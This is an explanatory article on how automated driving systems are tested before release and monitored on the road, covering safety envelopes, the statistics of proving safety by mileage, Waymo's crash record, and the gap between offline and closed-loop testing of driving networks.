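# Testing self-driving cars before deployment and monitoring them on the road: the case for safety envelopes around neural networks

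## What is the difference between design-time testing and run-time monitoring?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for sustained periods. This definition follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs how the European Union approves fully automated vehicles. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, and planning and signalling manoeuvres, but not choosing a destination or scheduling the trip. Driver assistance is different because the driver must still supervise the car, even when it holds its lane and speed. According to a text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, only an ADS permits the driver to disengage, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design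 domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the maker designed the system.

Engineers look for failures in a self-driving system at design time and at run time. Design time is the period before they release a given software version to drive, when they try to find the situations that would make it fail. Run time is the period when that version is driving, and the question is then whether anyone can rely on it at that moment.

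### From sensors to steering

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a motorway. A car in the next lane, at 15 m/s, drifts towards the lane line and then cuts in 10 m ahead.

In a modular design, several programs run in a chain, each passing its results to the next. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) lists five of these modules. Localisation uses satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar (a laser range-finder) to work out where the self-driving car is. Perception turns camera images, lidar points and radar signals into a list of nearby road users, including the other car, each with a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each one will go next, and here it should predict a lane change from the other car's drift. Planning picks a trajectory, in this case one that slows the self-driving car before the gap gets short. Control converts the trajectory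 into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Self-driving cars rely heavily on deep neural networks (DNNs) for perception and prediction, while planning and control rely more on hand-written logic and optimisation. A DNN is a function made up of many layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear step, often max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write a network of L layers as the composition f = f<sup>L</sup> ∘ … ∘ f<sup>1</sup>. The weights are set by a training algorithm, not a programmer. The algorithm adjusts them over many labelled examples until the outputs come close to the labels. For perception, the labels may be a class for every pixel of an image or boxes around the pedestrians in it.

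An end-to-end design replaces the separate modules with one learned model that turns sensor data directly into driving commands or a trajectory. *MarMot* (2023) describes the usual training data as camera images, each paired with the steering angle or throttle setting that a good driver would choose. Such a model need not contain an explicit list of objects. If it brakes late for a car cutting in, an engineer cannot simply look up whether it detected the car late or misjudged where the car was going.

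### Why a trained network has no specification

Engineers can write a specification for ordinary control software and check the code against it. They can trace a rule such as "release the parking brake only when the driver asks for it" to particular lines of code. For a perception network, the matching rule would be "report a car whenever a car is in view", but nobody can define a car in view in terms of pixel values. If somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network. Reading the code does not help either, because its multiplications and additions may all be correct while the weights still cause the network to miss a car half hidden by spray.

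Engineers have samples instead of a specification. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) bases its account of monitoring on this difference. A monitor for conventional software can raise an alarm when behaviour breaks a written rule, but a monitor for a learned system has to predict from samples whether the current input is safe. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan concede that engineers often formalise even the ODD only in part and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected. If the recordings contain few cut-ins under a low evening sun, engineers cannot determine from any document whether the network is fit for them.

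Engineers can prove some properties of a trained network. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that compute bounds containing every output a network could produce for a given range of inputs. If the input c to a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the unit's output z = max(0, c) satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ c and z ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l), and a solver can carry such linear bounds from layer to layer. One early algorithm could handle at most 20 hidden units; later ones handle much larger networks. But a person has to specify the property that the solver should prove. A common choice is robustness, meaning that small changes to a known image must not change the network's answer. A robustness proof covers only inputs close to the known images, so it leaves a large part of the possible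 inputs unexplored.

A network can therefore fail even though nothing has broken. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The European Commission uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a dead sensor, and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection, fog, or a foreseeable mistake by another road user. In the cut-in, an operational hazard might be a car 10 m ahead that the perception network does not detect, or one that it detects but that the prediction network predicts will stay in its own lane.

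### Before release and on the road

A system is dependable when people can justifiably rely on it to do its job in the conditions it meets. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) similarly defines a trustworthy system as one that behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures and harmful interactions with people and surroundings, including unpredictable events. Design-time testing and run-time monitoring provide different kinds of evidence about dependability. A test result covers a software version across many situations, and engineers can spend weeks on it. A monitoring result concerns one car over the next few seconds and is useless if it arrives late.

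Errors are also harder to detect at run time, because the vehicle has no correct answer to check the network's output against. A tester has one from a labelled recording or a simulator, and can see when the network misses a car, reports an object that doesn't exist, or gets an object's class or size wrong. A run-time monitor, the component that observes the driving system and raises an alarm when failure seems likely, has to rely on indirect signs, such as a disagreement between radar and camera or an object that vanishes from one image to the next.

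Researchers generally treat design-time testing and run-time monitoring as complementary. Cheng, Briand and Xie argue that nobody can exhaustively validate the learned parts of a self-driving system before deployment, and they present monitoring as a safeguard against hazards that design-time work misses. However, *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) found no systematic understanding of what analysis is possible at design time or how to combine it with analysis at run time. Global rules approved by a UN vehicle forum in June 2026 require simulation, track and road trials before approval and continuous monitoring after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force, and a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave states six months to object.

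Such rules can use "monitoring" to mean data collection rather than a component in the car. In EU law, "in-service monitoring" means that the manufacturer collects data from vehicles in use and other sources as evidence of how safely the system performs in the field. The manufacturer can learn from this data weeks later that a software version handles cut-ins badly, but this kind of monitoring does not make a car brake during a cut-in.

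### "Online testing" happens before release

The word "online" can be confusing because *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a kind of testing that takes place entirely at design time.

In offline testing, engineers feed a network stored inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Ul Haq and colleagues worked with networks that take a camera image and return a steering angle. For n images with correct angles θ<sub>i</sub> and predicted angles θ̂<sub>i</sub>, one measure of failure is the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ |θ<sub>i</sub> − θ̂<sub>i</sub>|. The images come in a fixed order, so a network that brakes too gently in a recording of the cut-in receives the same next image as one that brakes hard.

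In online testing, the network's commands affect the images it receives next. Each command moves a simulated vehicle, and the simulator produces the next camera image from the vehicle's new position. If the vehicle brakes gently, for example, the car ahead appears larger in the next image. Engineers then check whether a safety violation occurred, which Ul Haq and colleagues defined as the car straying 1.5 m or more from the centre of its lane. Online tests can also use a real car, but most engineers use a simulator because real-car tests are expensive and dangerous.

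In work on design-time testing, "online" means that outputs affect later inputs, but in work on run-time monitoring it means that the system is in service. Wörmann and colleagues, for example, list "online monitoring" and "online verification" as other names for watching a network during operation.

| | Offline testing | Online testing | Run-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Design time | Design time | Run time |
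| Setting | Network alone, stored inputs | Network in a simulated car, rarely a real one | Released system on the road |
| Do outputs change later inputs? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer available? | Yes, from labels | Yes, from the simulator | No |
| Result | Prediction error | Safety violation or none | Alarm or none |

### Tester, monitor and envelope in the cut-in

A scenario describes the road, weather and traffic over a short period, and engineers write it at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a slower car on a motorway moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the self-driving car". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, perhaps 15 to 30 m/s for the self-driving car, 10 to 30 m/s for the other car and 2 to 40 m for the gap. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, such as 20 m/s, 15 m/s and 10 m, so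 that a simulator can run it. The time to collision in this example is the gap divided by the closing speed, 10 m ÷ 5 m/s, or 2 seconds.

Before release, a tester runs many concrete versions of the logical scenario and looks for those that end in a crash. Crashes that no car could have avoided reveal little about the system, so the tester needs a criterion for separating fair cases from unfair ones. The 2022 text of the EU law provides one for cut-ins. The other vehicle must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and the time to collision is measured from when it has intruded more than 30 cm into the lane. If the closing speed is 20 km/h and the passengers wear belts, the ADS must avoid every collision in which more than 0.71 seconds remain at that point. At 60 km/h the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The example, with a closing speed of 18 km/h and 2 seconds remaining, is well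 within the fair cases, so after a crash there the engineers would have to retrain the network, repair another module or narrow the ODD.

A run-time monitor works while the car is driving, without access to the scenario's parameters or the correct answer. The monitor formulated by Cheng, Briand and Xie takes the latest messages from the car's own modules and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within a set number of seconds. Another type flags inputs that lie far from the training data. Both types must work quickly. The EU text assumes braking at 6 m/s², with a delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes act and 0.3 seconds to reach full force. On those figures, the self-driving car needs about 3.3 m of the 10 m gap to slow to the other car's speed, and the remaining 6.7 m closes in 1.3 seconds. A perception network that processes ten images a second could therefore miss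 the other car in 13 images before it was too late to avoid a collision by braking.

Wörmann and colleagues describe two ways to act on an alarm: the car can hand control to a human operator or to a less capable but safer system, or it can make its later decisions more cautious, for instance by reducing speed. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) treats a 1% rate of false alarms, those raised when the vehicle is in no danger, as unacceptable for automated driving. At ten images a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

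A safety envelope is the set of states and commands that its designers treat as safe, together with the mechanism that keeps the vehicle inside that set. If the network misses the car ahead and commands a steady 20 m/s, the envelope checks the command against a limit, such as a minimum gap calculated from the two cars' speeds and an assumed braking force. It blocks or replaces the command if the gap is too short. This check works regardless of why the network chose that speed, but the vehicle still needs a way to measure the gap.

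The fallback is what the vehicle does after the envelope rejects a command. One option is a simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, safer one and switches to the safer one when a monitor raises an alarm. For an ordinary cut-in, the vehicle may only need to brake to 15 m/s, let the gap grow and follow the other car. If a failure leaves the system unable to drive, EU law requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle warns others and stops in the safest possible place. It normally decelerates at no more than 4 m/s². Within that limit, stopping from 20 m/s takes at least 5 seconds and 50 m.

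## Why can't enough test driving prove the car safe before release?

The most direct evidence that a self-driving car is dependable would be a long record of driving without a death. In *Driving to safety*, written for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long that record would have to be, using human drivers as the standard. US traffic in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car does no worse, a maker would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

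### The arithmetic behind 275 million miles

Let p be the probability of a death in one mile. If p is the same for every mile and the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is almost exactly e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. The tester wants n to be so large that a car with a death rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

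e<sup>−pn</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

If cars drive n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 3/n per mile. Showing that the rate is no higher than p = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per mile therefore takes 275 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

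*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% measures how hard the test would have been for an unsafe car to pass. It is not the probability that the car is as safe as a human driver.

Matching human drivers is also a low standard. To show that a car causes 20% fewer deaths, it would have to be driven 4.97 billion miles, according to the RAND calculation. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance, and the safer car about 43. That difference of 11 is just large enough to pass a 95% test, which requires a difference of 1.645 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a count of 43 is about √43, or 6.6, so the test requires a difference of about 11 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles, so test driving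 alone could not provide the evidence.

Even these figures depend on generous assumptions. The miles must be independent, but cars in a fleet that drive through the same fog on the same morning are in effect repeating one trial. The miles must also be representative. The safety engineer Peter Bishop remarked that about one million miles would be enough to compare overall crash rates, which are far higher than death rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only under the same range and frequency of conditions that human drivers face. A million miles on quiet motorways would include few cases of another car cutting in. Finally, the software must stay the same throughout, because changing it in effect changes the driver being tested.

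### An older result about software

Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, had already raised this problem for software in general. Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence in their reliability. Zhao and colleagues call such requirements "ultra-high reliability", a term from the 1993 work.

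Airliners are the usual example, with a common target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a critical system. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years on one test rig. A clean record also supports only limited confidence about the future. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then observes t hours without a failure, the chance that the system will survive another t hours is only one in two.

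Matching human drivers is an easier target. Their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every three million hours at 30 mph, some 300 times the rate the airliner target allows. A large taxi fleet can therefore drive enough miles to support a claim of parity with human drivers within a few years of opening to the public. But developers often aim much higher. Zhao and colleagues mention goals of 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and for 100 times safer, the rule gives 27.5 billion miles.

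Makers of conventional critical software make up for the missing test hours with other evidence, such as simple designs and proofs that the code meets its specification. A driving network has no full specification, so machine learning makes operational testing more important without making it more feasible.

### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to combine road miles with earlier evidence. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. But nobody knows enough to specify a full prior for a car's fatality rate, and when the test produces few or no deaths, the answer depends largely on the invented prior.

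In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend. In the main example, these are a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε and a lower limit on the death rate, since tyres and engines can fail however well the software drives. Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

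If the test produces no deaths, the worst prior gives probability θ to a car that only just meets the goal ε and probability 1 − θ to a car just worse than the required rate p. The confidence c after n miles is then

c = θe<sup>−εn</sup> / [θe<sup>−εn</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−pn</sup>]

and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate, ε to a hundredth of that rate and c to 95%. They report results for θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, and the same formula gives the other two rows.

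| Prior confidence θ that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed to claim human parity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | none |

At even odds the method requires almost the same distance as the RAND calculation. Strong prior evidence cuts the distance to a quarter, and at θ = 0.95 the assessor is already as confident as the claim requires. The saving therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify θ, and it is hard to justify being 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and does something simple, such as bringing the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would set θ from the share of similar subsystems that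 later turned out to be as good as their makers had shown, but driverless cars do not yet have much history of that kind.

The method also cannot support a claim better than ε, however many failure-free miles the car drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better. Once deaths occur, it requires far more driving than the RAND calculation does. With 43 deaths, supporting the claim of 20% fewer deaths takes 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 4.97 billion.

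### Why the remaining risk lies in rare events

Engineers repair the failures that test driving finds, so the remaining risk comes increasingly from rare situations. Suppose that 1,000 different situations each cause the network to fail once per billion miles. Together they cause one failure per million miles, so 100 million miles of testing produce about 100 failures, from about 95 different situations. If engineers perfectly fix the failures in all 95 situations, 905 situations remain, and the failure rate falls by less than 10%.

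More generally, a situation that occurs with frequency r per mile has a probability e<sup>−rn</sup> of staying unseen for n miles, so the risk it is expected to contribute afterwards is r·e<sup>−rn</sup>. This risk is largest when r = 1/n, which means the situation occurs about once in the whole test distance. Engineers have already seen and dealt with the more common situations, and the much rarer ones each add little risk. But there may be very many situations that occur about once in the test distance. An ordinary cut-in will appear in the recordings thousands of times, but a cut-in by a lorry carrying a boat, in spray, under a low sun, may not appear at all. Some situations also arise only after the test ends, such as encounters with a new type of vehicle.

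Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, agrees that nobody can find every such case on the road. Its August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three freeway lanes, which the company rehearses in simulation because it is so hard to test in real traffic. Waymo also argues that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that simulators and supervised driving hide. If so, some of the evidence a maker would want before release becomes available only afterwards.

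### What Waymo's mileage can support

The August figure of 200 million driverless miles was already out of date, because Waymo reported in September that its cars had driven more than 270 million by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported growth of about 50 million miles a quarter. Over those 270 million miles, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

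Waymo makes these comparisons itself, using a method its researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, when the total was 56.7 million miles. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard or might have. The researchers then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records from the same cities and years.

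The first three rows below come from their study, and the other three from Waymo's data up to December 2025. The intervals for the Waymo rows are exact Poisson intervals, calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, assuming the human rate is known.

| Outcome | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
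| Non-fatal injury | 50 million | 14 | 75 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Death | 50 million | 0 | 1.1 | too few to estimate |
| Any injury | 170.7 million | 122 | 666 | 82% (78–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 170.7 million | 48 | 278 | 83% (77–87%) |
| Serious injury or death | 170.7 million | 3 | 38 | 92% (77–98%) |

The reduction in injuries is therefore far too large for chance to explain. Empty cars explain some of it, since a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of driverless cars with a national sample of human ones. People were hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but that second figure rose to 44% when the driverless car had someone aboard. On that comparison, empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap in severity. They cannot explain the whole reduction in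 injuries, because Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did.

The most relevant outcome for the cut-in is hitting the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues counted two such crashes by Waymos in 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, but with so few crashes the uncertainty interval for that reduction runs from 63% to 98%. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind at a 40% lower rate, but the interval for that reduction includes zero.

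All of these results are for ordinary streets. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, and Waymo still leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has too few miles on them. The results do not cover a cut-in at 20 m/s on a freeway or driving in snow. They also differ between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Other operators do not publish their mileage, so nobody can make the same calculation for them. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the car drives as well as an attentive person.

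Test mileage is least adequate for judging the risk of deaths. A car as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of finishing the IIHS study period without a fatal crash. Since then, the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) has listed three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of them apparently the Waymo's fault. One happened in Dallas in August 2026. The other two, a motorcyclist's death in Arizona and a pile-up in San Francisco that Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates to January 2025, fall within the 270 million miles. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. A car no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so even if the press missed no cases, the result falls just short of the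 usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

Waymo has driven nearly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but this doesn't complete the proof because the record includes deaths and covers only selected streets. Waymo also drove those miles after release, with many versions of its software.

### What retraining does to the record

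When engineers retrain a network to respond better when other cars cut in, training may change weights that also affect how the network detects cyclists. In conventional software, programmers can often show that changing one function doesn't affect another. After retraining a network, engineers have to test it again, and the old version's test miles count as evidence for the new version only to the extent that the engineers can argue it is no worse.

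Zhao and colleagues calculate how far version A's record can reduce the test driving that version B needs. Suppose the assessor had 90% confidence that A met a very demanding safety goal (θ = 0.9), and A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to claim human parity. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that B is at least as safe as A. If φ = 1, A's miles count in full and B needs none of its own. If φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million death-free miles. If φ = 0.8, B needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor is less confident that B is as good as A than they were that A met its goal. Driving A further cannot settle the doubt about B, because A's record gives no evidence against the worst case, in which A was excellent and retraining made B worse.

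At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's entire fleet would need five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million. Waymo describes retraining as a continuous cycle, so a version may well be replaced before it has driven enough miles to establish its own safety record.

Waymo pools all its software releases in its crash statistics. It argues that vehicle safety research normally pools data this way, as when studies of automatic braking combine several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Between December 2025 and June 2026 Waymo added about 100 million miles, and its two sets of totals imply roughly 60 injury crashes over those miles, or 0.6 per million miles, slightly below its earlier average of 0.71. That the average has not risen offers some reassurance about how Waymo checks new versions. But a new version could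 be better in common situations and worse in a rare one without raising the average, and Waymo has had to recall released software while its average stayed low.

A safety subsystem that stays the same across versions might preserve more of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that if a subsystem without machine learning catches most of the network's dangerous mistakes, the car's overall failure rate could stay roughly constant while the network changes. They call this only a first approximation. A retrained network makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching the new ones. Researchers have since tested this possibility in simulated driving.

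## Does testing the network alone reveal how the car will fail?

Makers cannot drive enough miles before release, so they also rely on cheaper tests. The cheapest, an offline test on stored images, catches some networks that drive badly. But a network can pass it and still steer a car out of its lane, because the score doesn't measure how each error affects the car.

### How small errors add up

The mean absolute error, the usual score for a steering network, does not depend on the direction or order of the errors. If one network always steers 1° too far left and another alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right, both have a mean absolute error of 1°, but the first car leaves its lane while the second only weaves slightly. A car with wheelbase b whose front wheels are off by a small constant angle δ, in radians, drifts about δs²/(2b) to one side over s metres of straight road.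 With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, an error of 1° moves the car 1.5 m sideways within 22 m, or 2.6 seconds at 30 km/h.

A network that learned by imitating human drivers may not steer back when the car drifts, because it was trained mostly on images from well-placed cars. Once the car drifts, the next image comes from a position that the training data barely cover, so the next error may be larger. Researchers call these compounding errors, an idea that *RoG-DAgger* (2026) credits to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell.

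Suppose, as a worst case, that a network makes a serious error on one image in 1,000 while the car is where a human would have put it, and never recovers after an error. In an offline test of 200 images, equal to ten seconds of driving at 20 images a second, it would produce 0.2 bad outputs on average. When the network is driving, every output after the first error is also bad, so the expected number rises to about εT²/2, where ε is the error rate and T is the number of images. Here that is 20 bad outputs.

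The same thing can happen with braking. *RoG-DAgger* reports that SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, encountered much shorter times to collision in simulation than its training data contained. If another car cuts in and a model brakes slightly late, it ends up closer to that car than a human driver would usually allow.

### Two experiments on steering networks

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online results in 2019 for two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, added a third, Komanda. All three came from a public competition run by the online school Udacity, and they control only steering, not braking or acceleration. They were trained on 33,808 images of human driving, and their mean errors were between 0.9° and 1.4° on 5,614 images from a second video.

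The researchers generated random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, varying 32 attributes of the road, vehicle, weather and surroundings. They first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. The mean error differed between real and simulated images by an average of 0.7° for Autumn and 0.6° for Komanda, but by 2.0° for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated images.

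The researchers then tested each network both ways in every scenario. A network failed offline if its mean error was 2.5° or more, and online if the car strayed more than about 1 m from the centre of its lane. They chose 2.5° to match the 1 m limit. At 30 km/h a car travels 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time, and a heading error of 2.5° moves it 1 m sideways over that distance.

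| Network and study | Scenarios | Failed online | Failed online but passed offline | Failed offline | Failed offline but passed online | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 2019 | 50 | 46 | 22 | 24 | 0 | 44% |
| Chauffeur, 2019 | 50 | 41 | 17 | 24 | 0 | 34% |
| Autumn, 2021 | 90 | 76 | 40 | 37 | 1 | 46% |
| Chauffeur, 2021 | 90 | 72 | 57 | 15 | 0 | 63% |
| Komanda, 2021 | 90 | 76 | 53 | 24 | 1 | 60% |

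In the 2021 study, offline testing missed 150 of the 224 online failures, or two-thirds. In one scenario the network was wrong by less than 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

The opposite disagreement, failing offline but passing online, was rare. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that large offline errors always led to severe violations online. Their 2021 data contain two exceptions, but in both the car came very close to the limit and the road was too short for it to drift further. A bigger reason for caution is that these networks failed online in 83% of the scenarios. If offline and online failures were unrelated, about 12 of the 76 scenarios that failed offline would have passed online. Only two did, so large offline errors do predict online failure, but networks that usually drive well would provide a harder test of whether they always do.

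### What this means for the order and cost of testing

It makes sense to test offline first, because a network with large errors is probably not worth simulating. A pass is much less informative. Of the 194 offline passes in the 2021 study, 150 were followed by an online failure. Engineers who simulated only the scenarios that a network had passed offline would have avoided 76 of 270 simulation runs, or 28%. Each run could take 20 to 30 minutes, and the whole study took about 350 hours to run just over 700 scenarios.

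Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which engineers could trust an offline result and skip the simulator. They trained a rule-learning algorithm on the scenarios and ran more simulations to check its rules. The best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time. The rules differed between networks. On curved roads, for example, the two kinds of test disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur. The researchers concluded that offline results could not reduce the amount of online testing, except for systems that only warn a driver, because a warning does not change the next image.

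These early results come from small networks trained on a single video and then tested on driving in simulated rain, snow and fog. Today's driving models are far larger and plan the car's speed as well as its path.

### Do better scores fix the problem?

A modern end-to-end planner usually outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds. Researchers who study such planners call offline tests "open-loop" and online tests "closed-loop". The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and those of the human driver. NAVSIM, now a leading benchmark, instead simulates a four-second plan against recorded traffic and computes

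NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the plan avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, C comfort, and EP progress. Because NC and DAC multiply the other terms, a plan that crashes can score zero however smooth it is.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

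| Open-loop score | Models | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error (lower is better) | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM, whole score | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM, progress only | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM, collisions only | 8 | 0.45 |

Displacement error has a correlation of −0.36 across seven models, which could easily be chance; a useful predictor would have a correlation near −1. The NAVSIM score does much better, although with eight models the uncertainty interval for its correlation is roughly 0.55 to 0.98. The collision term is a poor predictor partly because every model scores between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive has the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say their protocol leaves slow driving out of the driving score, so the cause is unclear.

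Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as a single family of models received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different designs.

Even a score that ranks models correctly may not show how often they fail. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. On NAVSIM's turns, four of the planners produced successful plans 86–95% of the time. In closed loop, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the planner and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of the turns. Most of the failures had little to do with traffic, and often the car left the road.

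Part of this gap may come from the simulators' images. In *Lao Siji*, the same laboratory's other study, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that DrivoR, which had the best NAVSIM score in their comparison, scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. They warn that such results partly reflect how unfamiliar the scenes look to planners that never trained there. *LaWanle* offers a cleaner comparison because it uses a planner, garage, that did train in AlpaSim. Garage planned a path more than 1 m from the human driver's in 2–3% of cases on images rendered from the human's positions inside junctions, and in 12% on images from the positions garage reached by itself.

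### Traffic that cannot react

Recorded traffic causes a separate problem, because it does not respond to the car under test. In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls replaying recorded data "insufficient" for this reason. It instead uses simulations in which other vehicles respond when its car brakes or swerves, but it gives no figures for how much replay misses. Suppose the human driver in the recorded cut-in barely slowed down. If the self-driving car brakes harder, the recorded car behind it keeps coming and hits it, so a sensible response causes a crash in the test. Wang and colleagues point out that replay can also make a self-driving car look safe when it cuts in too closely itself, because the other car continues as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve.

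Some closed-loop simulators still have this weakness. AlpaSim redraws the camera view to match the tested car's position, but in the *Lao Siji* tests the other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

### The rest of the car changes the result

Other software sits between the network and the wheels, and it can hide the network's errors or make them worse. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaced a planner's steering with its own steering towards the next point on the route. When they switched this off and repeated the test on ten routes, the planner UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while another planner, VAD, stayed at about 52. A dummy driver that ignored every sensor, kept a constant speed and steered towards the route points scored 48.6 with the default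 controller.

A closed-loop score can therefore also mislead, which affects the correlations above because they rely on Bench2Drive. UniAD was already last of the eight models on both benchmarks, so correcting its score would not change the ranking. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested the steering fix only on UniAD and VAD, so its effect on the other models is unknown.

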